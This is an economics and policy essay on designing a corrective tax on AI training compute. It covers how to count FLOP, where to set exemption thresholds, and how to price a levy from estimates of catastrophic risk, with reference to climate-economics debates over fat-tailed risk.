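A tax on chip-hours charges for using chips rather than owning them. Cloud companies already record how much compute each customer uses and whether it goes into training or into serving a finished model. But the largest developers can use chips in their own data centres, and Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on purchased compute would encourage more of them to do so. They think a tax that also covered internal use would have to be a fixed amount per unit, because internal use involves no sale to take a percentage of. A chip-hour also covers more computation on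 a faster chip, so a developer whose chips were twice as fast would finish the same run in half the hours and pay half the tax.

A charge per FLOP removes that distortion, but FLOP don't appear on any bill, so the developer has to calculate them. An auditor can check the figure against chip-hours by using Epoch AI's formula in reverse. If the developer of the stylised run reported only 2.5×10^26 FLOP, it would save $75 million in tax. But its 700 million chip-hours would then imply that the chips had run at 10 percent of their peak speed instead of 40 percent, and the developer would have to explain why.

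### How the law counts training compute

Regulators already use FLOP to decide which models need special attention. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). The European Commission can also designate such models itself. Since August 2, 2026, it has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Act may still apply to a model kept in-house (Andrš 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

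The American threshold is ten times higher. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set it at 10^26 FLOP, and states kept that figure after President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use it to define a "frontier model", and both place extra duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

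Congress has passed no equivalent, and the state laws may not last. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that runs to June 2026, reports that the administration wants a light federal law to override the state laws and has set up a task force to challenge them in court.

California's total covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Fine-tuning means adjusting a finished model with extra data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, and the software strengthens whatever led to the right answers. The total therefore includes nearly all the compute used on a model over its life, except the compute it uses to answer questions.

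These laws depend only on whether compute exceeds a threshold. A run of about 10^27 FLOP is far above either threshold, so it makes no difference whether the true figure is 0.9×10^27 or 1.1×10^27. Under the levy, that gap changes the bill by $20 million. A charge per FLOP therefore makes counting disputes matter for every run, not only for those near a threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan list several such disputes. Developers use existing models to generate synthetic training data, and it is unclear whether that compute should count. Runs fail midway, and engineers restart them from a saved copy. A future model might keep learning after release, which would blur the line between training and use. Developers also want AI to do more of their research, so a heavily taxed model might design a lightly taxed successor.

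A government could settle most of these questions by charging for all the compute a company uses to produce a model, including compute for generating synthetic data and for failed runs. This would overcharge somewhat, since a failed run probably adds little danger. But if failed runs were exempt, developers would have a reason to label as many runs as possible as failures. Learning after release is harder to cover, because the only simple way is to also tax the compute used to serve customers.

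### Why compute is becoming a weaker guide to danger

Even a perfect count of compute would miss some of what makes a model capable. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It did much better than rival models at mathematics and coding. A far smaller version, o1-mini, also did much better than many of the leading models, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. They reported in July 2025 that work after the main run took 10 to 20 percent of a model's training compute, and that many observers expected this share to grow. If the levy covered only the main run, a 20 percent share would cut the charge on the stylised run from $100 million to $80 million.

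Including reinforcement learning in the count, as California does, recovers the missing $20 million. But a flat rate per FLOP would still charge the same for reinforcement learning as for ordinary training, even though a FLOP of reinforcement learning may add more ability.

Models such as o1 also do better when they have more time to think, so a developer can make them more capable by using more compute when they answer questions. A training levy doesn't tax that compute, and by making training more expensive, it encourages developers to rely on thinking time instead. The levy has the same gap when a developer runs hundreds of small models as a team. Each may have cost little to train, but the team may still be more dangerous than one large model.

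Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation. The small model acquires much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. If a company used the model from the stylised run to train another with 2×10^25 FLOP, the levy on the copy would be $2 million, compared with $100 million for the original. The copy may well add less danger, but a fiftieth of the charge is probably too little if the company making it is a rival that takes fewer precautions.

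In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of using models to reach a given benchmark score has also been falling about 13-fold a year. Training costs need not fall at the same rate. Better chips explain only a small part of the decline, since a dollar of hardware buys about 1.5 times as much performance each year. Most of the rest must come from better methods, smaller models and lower prices.

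Suppose, cautiously, that the training compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. An ability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take about 1.1×10^26 in two years, and the levy on it would drop from $100 million to $11 million. A year after that, the compute would fall below the American threshold. Irwin and colleagues raise the same problem for taxes meant to replace lost wages. When a developer halves the FLOP a task needs, the tax halves too, though the task is worth as much as before.

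A government could respond by raising the rate every year. To keep the charge at $100 million in the example, the rate would have to reach about $9 million a block after two years. By then, better chips would have cut the cost of a block from $10 million to about $4.5 million, so the levy would be twice the cost of the compute. The higher rate would also apply to much larger runs at the frontier. A levy raised to keep up with better methods would therefore soon make up most of the cost of training, which is a reason to review the rate often rather than fix a formula in advance.

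Compute can still serve as a base for the levy. The largest training runs have kept growing about fivefold a year, although Caputo thought in early 2025 that ordinary training might be reaching its limits. Companies would be unlikely to pay for that growth if extra compute had no benefit. With the methods available at any one time, a bigger run still tends to produce a more capable model, so the levy pushes the developer's choice of size in the right direction. But compute is a weak basis for comparing models from different years, and the levy makes alternatives to training more attractive.

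### The arithmetic of a threshold

A levy would probably exempt small runs, to avoid tax inspections of university laboratories. If the exemption ended at 10^26 FLOP, the government could tax either all the compute of a run that passes this threshold or only the compute above it. The two designs would raise almost the same amount of money from runs far above the threshold.

| Size of run | Cost of compute | Levy on all compute once the run passes 10^26 | Levy only on compute above 10^26 |
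|---|---|---|---|
| 10 blocks (10^26 FLOP) | $100 million | $0 | $0 |
| 11 blocks | $110 million | $11 million | $1 million |
| 20 blocks | $200 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| 100 blocks (10^27 FLOP) | $1 billion | $100 million | $90 million |

The two levies have very different effects near the line. If crossing it makes all compute taxable, the eleventh block costs the developer $21 million, of which $11 million is tax. The twelfth costs only $11 million, of which $1 million is tax. Suppose every block past the line is worth $12 million, or $2 million more than its compute. Each one then adds $1 million of profit after its own tax, so the developer must add more than ten to recover the $10 million of tax on the first ten. A developer with enough data or chips for only 15 blocks would therefore stop at ten. If the levy covers only compute above the line, each extra block still adds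 $1 million of profit, and the same developer would train with all 15.

The developer that stops short uses less compute, but for a bad reason. The fifteenth block is hardly more dangerous than the tenth, yet the tax jumps between them as if it were much more so. The jump has little effect on a developer planning 100 blocks, so the levy most distorts the decisions of the companies that contribute least to the risk. *SB 53 FAQs*, a guide to the California bill written while it was still a draft, reports an expert estimate that a run at the bill's compute threshold costs in the high tens of millions of dollars. The largest runs cost several times that.

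The jump could even land on a company that did almost none of the training. Suppose a developer stops at 9.95×10^25 FLOP, and a customer then spends $1 million adapting the model. Under a cumulative count like California's, the total passes 10^26, and someone owes about $10 million. Faivre and Cen worry that taxing every form of training would discourage companies from adapting models to their own needs, and a jump of this kind would strongly discourage them.

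Taxing only the compute above the line avoids all this and loses little revenue. The government would give up $10 million on the stylised run, which it could recover by charging about $1.1 million a block instead of $1 million. Some developers would still stop at the line, but only those whose next block is worth less than $11 million, and the tax is meant to change such decisions.

### Splitting runs and moving the line

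An exemption for each run encourages developers to split training into more runs. A developer could train to 10^26 FLOP, declare the model finished and begin a "new" run on top of it. Counting a model's compute cumulatively prevents this, but the developer could still train ten separate models of 10^26 FLOP each and pay nothing, saving $90 million compared with a single run of 10^27 FLOP. Ten medium-sized models are usually less capable than one large one, so this response would reduce risk to some extent. But a developer that can make the ten work well together would keep more of the capability and still avoid the tax.

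The simplest fix is to exempt the first 10^26 FLOP that each company uses in a year, however many runs it divides them into. The developer then owes $90 million either way. But an annual total includes experiments as well as final runs. Epoch AI estimates that final runs were only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development spending, so the tax base could be several times larger, and the levy would slow research in general. That might be desirable if the danger comes from progress itself, but the government should set a lower rate than it would for final runs alone.

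The threshold also has to remain suitable as AI changes. Three rules that would set roughly the same threshold today, when the largest runs use about 3×10^26 FLOP, would set very different ones in two years if Epoch AI's growth trends continue. A fixed threshold would stay at 10^26 FLOP. One set at $100 million of compute would rise to about 2.2×10^26, because the same money would buy more compute. One set at 30 percent of the largest run, like the one that the commenter on Sammet and Wale's proposal suggested, would rise to about 2.3×10^27. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, combined the first two rules. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations whose compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, according to a California Assembly analysis.

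If the exemption threshold rises with the frontier, a company could repeat the stylised run in 2028 and pay nothing, although better methods would probably make its model more capable than today's version. A threshold that keeps pace with the frontier has to rise every year, whereas one tied to a fixed level of capability has to fall as methods improve. The choice between them depends on whether companies behind the frontier add much danger. Tying the threshold to the frontier also gives the leading company an odd influence over the levy, because its largest run sets the exemption for everybody, including its own next run.

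Somebody would need the authority to change the threshold. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and want policymakers to be able to replace the metric as well as the number. KPMG's comparison of state laws lists the Department of Technology in California, and a new office in New York, as responsible for updating definitions. But California's legislators removed a provision from SB 53 that would have let the Attorney General adjust a definition by regulation, according to another California Assembly analysis. They would probably be even more reluctant to let an agency decide who owes tens of millions of dollars.

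### Charging the firm

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that governments should regulate companies instead of models because compute thresholds have weaknesses. Their sample statute covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI companies to banks, whose products change too quickly for a regulator to approve one at a time and can become risky overnight. Drug regulators can approve single products because what a drugmaker does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes that drug more dangerous.

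Some dangers also have little to do with any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee who is sabotaging its safety systems. Two models might be dangerous only in combination, if one is a skilled autonomous agent and the other can give instructions for making a pathogen.

This is a good case for applying safety rules to firms, but not for taxing their spending. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on research and development. A 1 percent tax on that budget raises $100 million, as much as the levy on the stylised run, but it adds only $100,000 to the cost of the next $10 million block, a tenth of what the levy adds. Matching the levy's incentive would take a 10 percent tax, which would cost the developer $1 billion and fall as heavily on safety researchers' salaries as on training.

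The firm is more useful for deciding who has to file a return. A test based on research spending would catch a well-funded developer that has no product yet, which the $500 million revenue tests in California and New York would miss. It would also determine which companies share one annual exemption. A developer could try to divide its runs among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan note that banking and labour law can already treat companies under common control as one. With so few firms at the frontier, this would also be easy to see.

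At least one state has begun to charge AI developers at the firm level. According to KPMG, its law makes each large frontier developer pay its share of the cost of administering it. The fee is meant to fund the regulator, not to change what developers train.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that regulating only the largest firms would leave a gap if highly dangerous abilities spread to companies well behind the frontier. Falling costs make that spread more likely. A levy with a generous exemption has the same gap, and lowering the exemption far enough to close it would tax much harmless work.

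### Matching the base to the danger

No single tax base covers both the danger of training a stronger model and the danger of keeping a capable one in use. Cumulative training FLOP above a per-company exemption suits the danger from training, because the developer pays as it trains the model and can reduce the levy by using less compute.

The danger from using a model calls for a charge that continues after training ends, and what to charge for depends on how that danger grows. In Gan's formula, the danger depends on how capable the model is and how long it stays in use, but not on the number of copies, so the matching charge would be a monthly fee for each model above some level of capability. Guerreiro and colleagues model harm as growing with the number of users, which suggests charging for the compute that serves them. A token tax approximates this for paying customers, but it misses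 models that a developer uses only internally, perhaps to speed up its own research. A charge on the chip-hours used to run models would cover them.

The risks of theft and sabotage have no natural unit to tax, and security rules suit them better than a tax would. If a government could introduce only one charge, a tax on training FLOP would be the strongest candidate, because it falls due before a dangerous model exists and auditors can check it against chip records. But the more developers can replace training by letting models think for longer, the sooner the government would also need to tax the compute used to run them.

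## Setting the rate when the harm is rare and enormous

A government that has decided to tax training FLOP still needs a price per block. For a corrective levy, the formula is short:

levy on a run = (rise in the probability of catastrophe that the run causes × loss if the catastrophe happens) − benefits to outsiders that nobody pays for

The last term covers gains such as what other companies learn from the developer's methods. The loss excludes what the developer itself could lose, because the developer already counts that.

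Suppose a catastrophe would kill everyone in the United States, about 340 million people, and the government counts only those deaths. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Economists call this the value of a statistical life and infer it from what people pay for small cuts in their risk of death. At that value, the loss would be $3.4 quadrillion, more than 100 times the country's annual output. A developer with $1 trillion at stake would bear about 0.03 percent of that, so deducting its share hardly changes the levy. If we assume for now that the stylised run of 10^27 FLOP has no benefits for others, the levy on it depends only on the probability of the catastrophe.

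| Rise in probability caused by the run | Expected deaths | Levy on the run | Levy per block | Levy relative to the $1 billion of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 3.4 | $34 million | $340,000 | 3.4 percent |
| 1 in 1 million | 340 | $3.4 billion | $34 million | 3.4 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 34,000 | $340 billion | $3.4 billion | 340 times |

The example rate of $1 million per block is correct if the run raises the probability by about one in 34 million. At one in 3.4 million, the levy equals the cost of the compute. At one in 10,000, almost no company could pay the levy, so it would work much like a ban. At one in a billion, the levy is $3.4 million, which a developer would hardly notice. A tax makes sense only in the middle of this range, where it is large enough to affect a decision and small enough that some runs go ahead.

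An official who doesn't know which row is right can't settle the matter by averaging, because the highest estimate the official takes at all seriously will largely determine the rate. Giving the three rows equal weight produces a levy of about $114 billion, nearly all of it from the last row. Even if the official thought that row only 1 percent likely, it would add $3.4 billion to the levy.

The size of the loss matters less. Valuing the world's other eight billion people at the US figure would multiply every entry by about 24, while the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 10,000.

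### Putting a value on the loss

The paper behind Jones's slides gives the fullest account of what avoiding such a loss is worth. It begins with Covid-19, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent and cut back their economic activity so much that they lost nearly 4 percent of GDP. Jones doesn't argue that this was the right amount, but their response suggests that people will give up a lot to avoid a small chance of death.

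The value of a statistical life supports the same conclusion. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger would arrive within two decades, the payment spread over that period would be roughly 5 percent of GDP a year.

That is what safety would be worth if money could buy it outright. Jones's model also allows for how well the spending works. At the best level of spending,

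share of income spent ÷ share consumed = responsiveness of the risk to spending × size of the risk × value of remaining life, in years of consumption

With deliberately low values, a 1 percent increase in spending cuts the risk by 0.01 percent of its level, the risk is 1 percent, and an average American's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption. Multiplying 0.01, 0.01 and 180 gives 0.018, so spending should be about 1.8 percent of GDP.

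The full model gives larger numbers. In the baseline, the 1 percent risk arrives after ten years, safety spending could remove at most half of it, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the ten years. If the risk is 0.5 percent, this falls to 8.3 percent. If spending could remove at most a fifth of the risk instead of half, the figure is 5.9 percent.

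Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including risks anywhere from 0 to 2 percent. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly those in which the risk was small and hard to reduce. Lowering the assumed baseline risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent is enough to bring the best amount down to zero.

The valuation of the loss carries over to a levy, but these percentages are not tax rates. Jones's calculation depends on how much another dollar of safety spending lowers the risk, while a levy's rate depends on how much another block of compute raises it. Nobody has measured either effect.

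The $10 million value of a life has a known weakness when applied to extinction, because economists derive it from small risks. If workers accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds one in 10,000 to their risk of death, economists put the value of a life at $10 million, but few of those workers could pay $10 million to avoid certain death. The problem is not serious for a single training run with a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, because the charge is $10 per American, well within the range that the evidence covers. It becomes serious when a government adds up the charges on every run over a decade, because the total could exceed what people can pay.

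Correcting another weakness would raise the figure. Someone who accepts a dangerous job expects family, country and most of what they care about to survive them. Extinction would also end all later generations, which Jones's baseline leaves out. Adding a single future generation the size of today's population, with full lives ahead of it, triples the value at stake and raises the best level of spending from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. The same adjustment would triple every levy in the table above. Counting the next thousand generations would multiply the value at stake much further, and economists have no agreed way to decide how many to count.

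### The danger that one run adds

Published estimates of the probability mostly concern the total risk from AI. Jones cites a survey by Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. Their median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording, and the mean was above 10 percent. Forecasters with a strong record of predicting world events tend to give lower estimates. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median such forecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, compared with 3 percent for the median AI expert.

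These estimates are not directly comparable, since they cover different periods and some include outcomes short of extinction. The probabilities of 25 and 75 percent in Gan's race model are higher still, but they apply to a takeoff at full speed.

Agreeing on the total risk would not be enough to set the levy, because the risk must also be divided among its causes. Suppose the risk is 5 percent and comes entirely from 1,000 large training runs that contribute equally. Each run then adds a risk of one in 20,000, and the levy on each is $170 billion. A levy of $100 million would be right only if a run were one of 1.7 million equal contributors. Even at the forecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent, it would have to be one of about 130,000. Anyone who accepts these estimates and still favours a modest levy must therefore think that a typical run accounts for very little of the total risk.

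That view is defensible. Most of the danger may come from a few future models, or from thieves and careless users after training. A run may also add little risk if a rival is about to train a similar model anyway, but this last argument can make the levy too low. Suppose two labs each plan a run, and the probability of catastrophe rises by one in 10,000 if one or both go ahead. Neither lab would reduce the risk by cancelling only its own run, so a levy based on each lab's separate effect would be zero, although the two runs together impose an expected loss of $340 billion.

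A levy that applies to both labs can charge for the joint effect, for example $170 billion each. Economists have divided up shared risk this way for banks. *Measuring Systemic Risk* (Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues, 2010) describes work by Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis that uses game theory to allocate a capital charge to each institution according to its importance to the system. Somebody must estimate the total before the method can divide it.

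The risk report that a frontier developer publishes with a new model is the closest thing to an estimate for a single run. These reports generally rate the danger in words such as "low" instead of giving a probability. "Low" could describe any row of the table, where the levy ranges from $34 million to $340 billion. A tax based on the rating would also encourage developers to word their reports mildly, just as a tax on test results would encourage them not to test.

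A government could ask a panel of outside experts to estimate the added probability before each run. This would at least reveal their disagreements, but it would not make the estimates reliable. People have little practice distinguishing one in a million from one in 100 million, and the events are so rare that no panel would ever learn which of its members had been right.

### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

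The calculation so far treats catastrophe as a single event with a single loss. Real disasters vary in size, and the chance of the worst ones can outweigh everything else in the calculation. The economist Martin Weitzman made the best-known argument of this kind, about climate change, and called his result the dismal theorem.

The theorem is about the extreme end, or tail, of a probability distribution. In a thin tail, such as the bell curve's, the probability of larger outcomes falls exponentially or faster, while in a fat tail it falls more slowly. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2011) compares two distributions for the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both give a 50 percent chance of at least 3°C and a 15 percent chance of at least 4.5°C. The two would be hard to distinguish from ordinary observations, but the chance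 of 10°C or more is 1.4 percent under the fat-tailed distribution and less than one in a million under the bell curve.

The theorem combines a fat tail with the standard assumption that an extra unit of consumption is worth more when people have less. In a common version, halving consumption makes the next unit four times as valuable. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asks how much consumption people would give up today to guarantee one extra unit in an uncertain future. The answer depends on a sum over possible futures, in which the probability of each is multiplied by the value of an extra unit there.

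Suppose the possible disasters are one halving of consumption, two halvings, three, and so on, with probabilities proportional to 1, 1/2^4, 1/3^4 and so on. Each further halving makes a unit of consumption worth four times as much. Two halvings are 16 times less likely than one, so they contribute a quarter as much to the expected value of a unit. Three contribute about 80 percent as much as two, and four contribute about 27 percent more than three. From there each further halving contributes more than the last, because the probability shrinks by a smaller and smaller factor while the value always quadruples, so the total has no limit. If the exponent were 100 instead of 4, the contributions would still start to grow, but only after about 72 halvings. With a bell curve, the probability shrinks by a larger factor at each step, so the contributions eventually shrink toward zero and the total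 is finite.

Weitzman's key step is to show that the fat tail arises from ignorance. Suppose that consumption growth follows a bell curve whose width nobody knows. People have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, and they may underestimate it. Allowing for this turns the bell curve into a Student's t distribution, which has a fat tail. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number gets rid of it. As disasters get larger, their probability falls as a power of their size, while the value of a unit of consumption rises exponentially, so the rise in value eventually outweighs the fall in probability.

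An infinite answer can't guide policy, so Weitzman sets a floor on consumption at the level where civilisation ends. The floor depends on how much people would pay to reduce the risk of that ending. If civilisation's value per person is 100 times annual consumption, roughly the usual figure for a single life, the floor is about 1 percent of today's consumption. At 1,000 times, it is about 0.1 percent. Weitzman thinks the usual figure may be "much too small" for this purpose. He proves that as the value placed on civilisation rises, the answer rises without limit, however much data people have, so cost-benefit analysis depends mainly on a number that nobody knows well.

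This fits AI better than climate change in one respect. Climate scientists have ice-core records going back hundreds of thousands of years, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. However, the loss can be no greater than extinction, so the levy on the stylised run is finite whatever the shape of the tail. The difficulty is then in estimating the size of that maximum loss and the probability of reaching it.

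### Two replies to Weitzman

William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who built one of the most widely used climate models, replied first. His *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) concluded that the theorem's conditions do not hold in a wide range of uncertain situations. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) explains why. The tail has to be very fat or people have to be very averse to risk, and in either case the value of a unit of consumption has to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero.

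That last condition has absurd consequences. Suppose $10 trillion would deflect an asteroid that might destroy all life. Under Weitzman's assumption, people should pay it even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^20, or far smaller. Societies accept tiny risks of destruction when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

Nordhaus also looked at how fat the tail has been in practice, using output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output per person fell by at least 15 percent in 11 percent of the ten-year periods, and by more than half in 1.1 percent. In Nordhaus's simplified version of the theorem, expected losses become infinite only if a standard measure of risk aversion exceeds one plus the exponent of the tail. The exponent for all these falls was about 4.2, so risk aversion would have to be above 5.2, which is higher than economists normally find.

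The evidence is weaker for the very worst cases. Among falls of more than 70 percent, Nordhaus's exponent was about 2.4, with a wide margin of error, so risk aversion of about 3.4 would be enough. Robert Pindyck, an MIT economist who also disputes the theorem, says estimates of risk aversion in the macroeconomics and finance literature range from 1.5 to 4. National disasters also understate what a global one could do, because a ruined country can trade with and receive aid from the rest of the world.

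More important for a levy, Nordhaus also points out in the same paper that the theorem concerns the size of the expected loss and contains no policy. If no technology could stop the largest asteroids, the right amount to spend on them would be nothing, even though the expected loss might be infinite. Similarly, a levy depends on how much a run changes the danger, and an enormous total loss doesn't by itself make that change large. Nordhaus still thinks that tail events deserve careful attention, and lists "robotic enslavement" among the exotic ones.

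Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, accepts that the distribution of warming may have a fat tail but caps the value of an extra unit of consumption. In the model, warming of T degrees divides consumption by 1 + T, which makes an extra unit worth (1 + T)² times its value without warming. Pindyck then compares a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution, each with about a 10 percent chance of warming above 4.5°C.

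Without a cap on the value of an extra unit of consumption, its expected value is 13 times normal under the thin tail and infinite under the fat one. In Pindyck's formulas, if the value stops rising at 5°C, when consumption has fallen by 83 percent, the expected value is about 10.4 times normal under the thin tail and 7.9 times under the fat one. The thin tail then justifies more spending because it puts more probability on moderately bad outcomes. If the value stops rising at 20°C, the expected value is 13 times normal under the thin tail and 20.8 times under the fat one. How much spending is justified therefore depends as much on the cap as on the tail, and anyone setting a levy has to decide both.

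Pindyck adds a practical objection to any policy that treats one catastrophe in isolation. If people would pay 10 percent of GDP to avoid each of twelve possible disasters, the total is 120 percent of GDP. Money spent on AI risk can't also be spent on nuclear terrorism, engineered viruses or climate change. This is a good reason to discount the largest of Jones's spending shares, which leave out other catastrophes. The objection matters less for a levy, because its cost to society is the value of the training runs it deters, and a government could forgo those without cutting its spending on other dangers.

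### Market prices as a measure of risk

Economists can estimate the danger banks pose without asking people for probabilities. Acharya and colleagues model a regulator that worries about the government's losses when it has guaranteed a failed bank's debts, and about the damage to the economy when the banking system as a whole has too little capital to keep lending. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before the bank's creditors lose anything.

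The best tax on each bank has a separate part for each cost the bank imposes. The part for harm to the whole system depends on the bank's systemic expected shortfall, which is how much capital it would lack in a crisis that left the whole system short of capital. If there is a 2 percent chance of a crisis next year, the bank would be $10 billion short in one, and each missing dollar costs the rest of the economy 50 cents, that part of the tax is about $100 million.

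The shortfall can be observed, at least approximately. Acharya and colleagues calculate a bank's average stock return on the worst 5 percent of days for the stock market, which they call its marginal expected shortfall. A bank whose shares fall sharply on those days is likely to be weak in a crisis, and heavy borrowing relative to its capital makes it weaker still.

"Measuring Systemic Risk" tested its measures on the crisis of 2007 to 2009, using pre-crisis data. It compared the predictions with the capital shortages regulators found in the 2009 stress tests, the fall in large financial firms' share prices, and the rise in the cost of insuring their debts against default. Together, a firm's marginal expected shortfall (its average loss on the market's worst days) and its borrowing significantly predicted which firms would do badly. The measures banks and regulators had traditionally used,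 a firm's volatility and its losses on its own worst days, predicted little.

Later tests were more mixed. *Backtesting Marginal Expected Shortfall and Related Systemic Risk Measures* (Banulescu-Radu, Hurlin and colleagues, 2019) found that a standard statistical model gave valid forecasts of marginal expected shortfall for US financial institutions over a medium-term horizon. But *How useful is the Marginal Expected Shortfall for the measurement of systemic exposure?* (Idier, Lame and Mésonnier, 2014) found that, for 68 large US banks, ordinary balance-sheet ratios predicted losses in the crisis better than the market measure did. Falls in share prices are also easier to forecast than crises, because bad days are common and crises are rare.

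AI has no equivalent of these prices. Bad days in the stock market can stand in for a banking crisis because a crisis is largely a worse version of a bad day. An AI company's shares fall when investors expect weaker demand or a stronger competitor, and neither has much to do with losing control of a model. Investors also have no reason to price in extinction, because nobody would be alive to be paid. Insurance premiums might help in estimating the risk of smaller disasters that an insurer could survive.

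Even for banks, market prices determine only part of the rate. They help rank the firms, but the government still has to estimate from past crises how likely another one is and how much each missing dollar of capital costs everyone else. An AI levy could use the same structure, charging each developer for what it adds to a failure of the whole system, but both estimates would have to come from judgement.

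### The case for subsidising compute

The last term in the formula, the benefits to outsiders, could in principle be larger than the harm. The economist Brian Albrecht argued this in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (June 2026), a response to Andrew Yang's campaign for a compute tax. He first applies two results from tax theory, that governments should avoid taxing business inputs and that they should avoid taxing capital. Compute is both, and a tax on it raises the price of everything that businesses make with it, from drug discovery to fraud detection.

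These results are about raising money at the lowest cost to the economy. They don't rule out a corrective tax on an input that harms other people, so Albrecht turns to Pigou's principle and asks whether compute should be taxed or subsidized. Compute may bring two kinds of benefit that its buyers don't pay for, and both would justify a subsidy. As chipmakers produce more chips, they learn to make them more cheaply, and later buyers gain. Compute is also a general-purpose technology, like steam or electricity, and people keep finding new uses for it that earn its producers nothing.

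Albrecht acknowledges that the learning may happen almost entirely inside Nvidia, which would then collect the gains itself. Albrecht is also sceptical of externality arguments in general, because people can assert a benefit or a danger of any size, and doubts that anyone knows how to design the subsidy. Albrecht concludes only that the case for a corrective tax is "not obvious".

Across the worked range, whether the objection succeeds depends on how much the stylised run raises the probability of catastrophe. If the increase is one in 100 million, unpaid benefits worth 3.4 percent of the run's cost would cancel the levy, which is plausible. At one in a million, the benefits would have to be worth 3.4 times the cost of the run, and at one in 10,000, 340 times.

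Those larger figures are less implausible than they look, because AI might also save lives. In a set of slides, Jones calculates the one-time risk of extinction people would accept in exchange for economic growth of 10 percent a year. Under one common assumption about how much people value extra income, they would accept 33 percent. If they were more averse to risk, they would accept 2 percent or less, because extra consumption would be worth little to them compared with staying alive. But if AI also halved the death rate, even these more risk-averse people would accept about 25 percent.

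This can be applied roughly to a single run. About 350 Americans die every hour, so halving the death rate would save about 175 lives an hour. At a risk of one in a million, the stylised run causes 340 expected deaths, which would be offset if it also brought forward a world with half the death rate by two hours. At one in 10,000, it would have to bring that world forward by about eight days.

There are good reasons not to take this at face value. Most people who die in a given year are old, while an extinction would also kill everyone with decades left to live. Customers would pay for many of the treatments, and this term of the formula should exclude benefits they pay for. A delay would only postpone the medical gains, except for people who die waiting, whereas extinction would deny them to everyone who would have lived later. The training run that the levy discourages might also have had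 little to do with medicine. Still, a government that counts speculative deaths from a training run has no principled reason to leave out speculative lives saved by the run.

The spillovers are a better reason to support them directly than to leave training untaxed. A government can pay for medical uses of AI, or for cheaper access to models, without rewarding a developer for making its next run larger. A training levy does not tax the compute used to serve customers, which supports most of the uses Albrecht describes. What rivals learn from a training run also speeds them up, so in a race some of the spillover is part of the danger.

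The blog Bayesian Investor replied to Albrecht in July 2026 that avoiding outcomes from which people can't recover will soon be a better aim for policy than increasing wealth. That is close to the reasoning behind a corrective levy, but the blog defends a temporary tax to raise money if AI suddenly replaced many workers and pushed the government towards a debt crisis. Slower adoption of robots would be only "a minor bonus".

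### Choosing a target and adjusting the tax

In 1971, when economists were equally unable to put a price on most pollution, William Baumol and Wallace Oates proposed a way to set a tax without calculating the damage that each unit of pollution does. The government chooses an acceptable level of pollution, using whatever evidence it has, then sets a tax and raises or lowers the rate until pollution reaches that level.

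The tax still has an advantage over ordering every factory to cut by the same amount. All the factories face the same rate, so each one makes the cuts that cost it less than the tax and pays the tax on the rest. The cuts happen wherever they are cheapest, even though the government doesn't know where that is.

For AI, officials can't observe the probability of catastrophe, so they need a target they can observe, such as the growth of the largest training run. On Epoch AI's trend, a largest run of 3×10^26 FLOP this year would become 1.5×10^27 next year. A government might decide that safety research can keep up only if the largest run at most doubles, to 6×10^26. It could start with a levy of $1 million per block. If the largest run still reached 1.2×10^27, it would raise the rate and try again.

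The rate that eventually met the target would also imply a specific figure for the added risk of catastrophe, which people could use to judge the target. Suppose the rate was $30 million per block. On the US figures, that is the correct price if a run of 100 blocks raises the probability of catastrophe by about one in 1.1 million. People who think the true figure is one in 100 million could object that the target is much too strict, and people who think it is one in 10,000 could object that it is far too loose.

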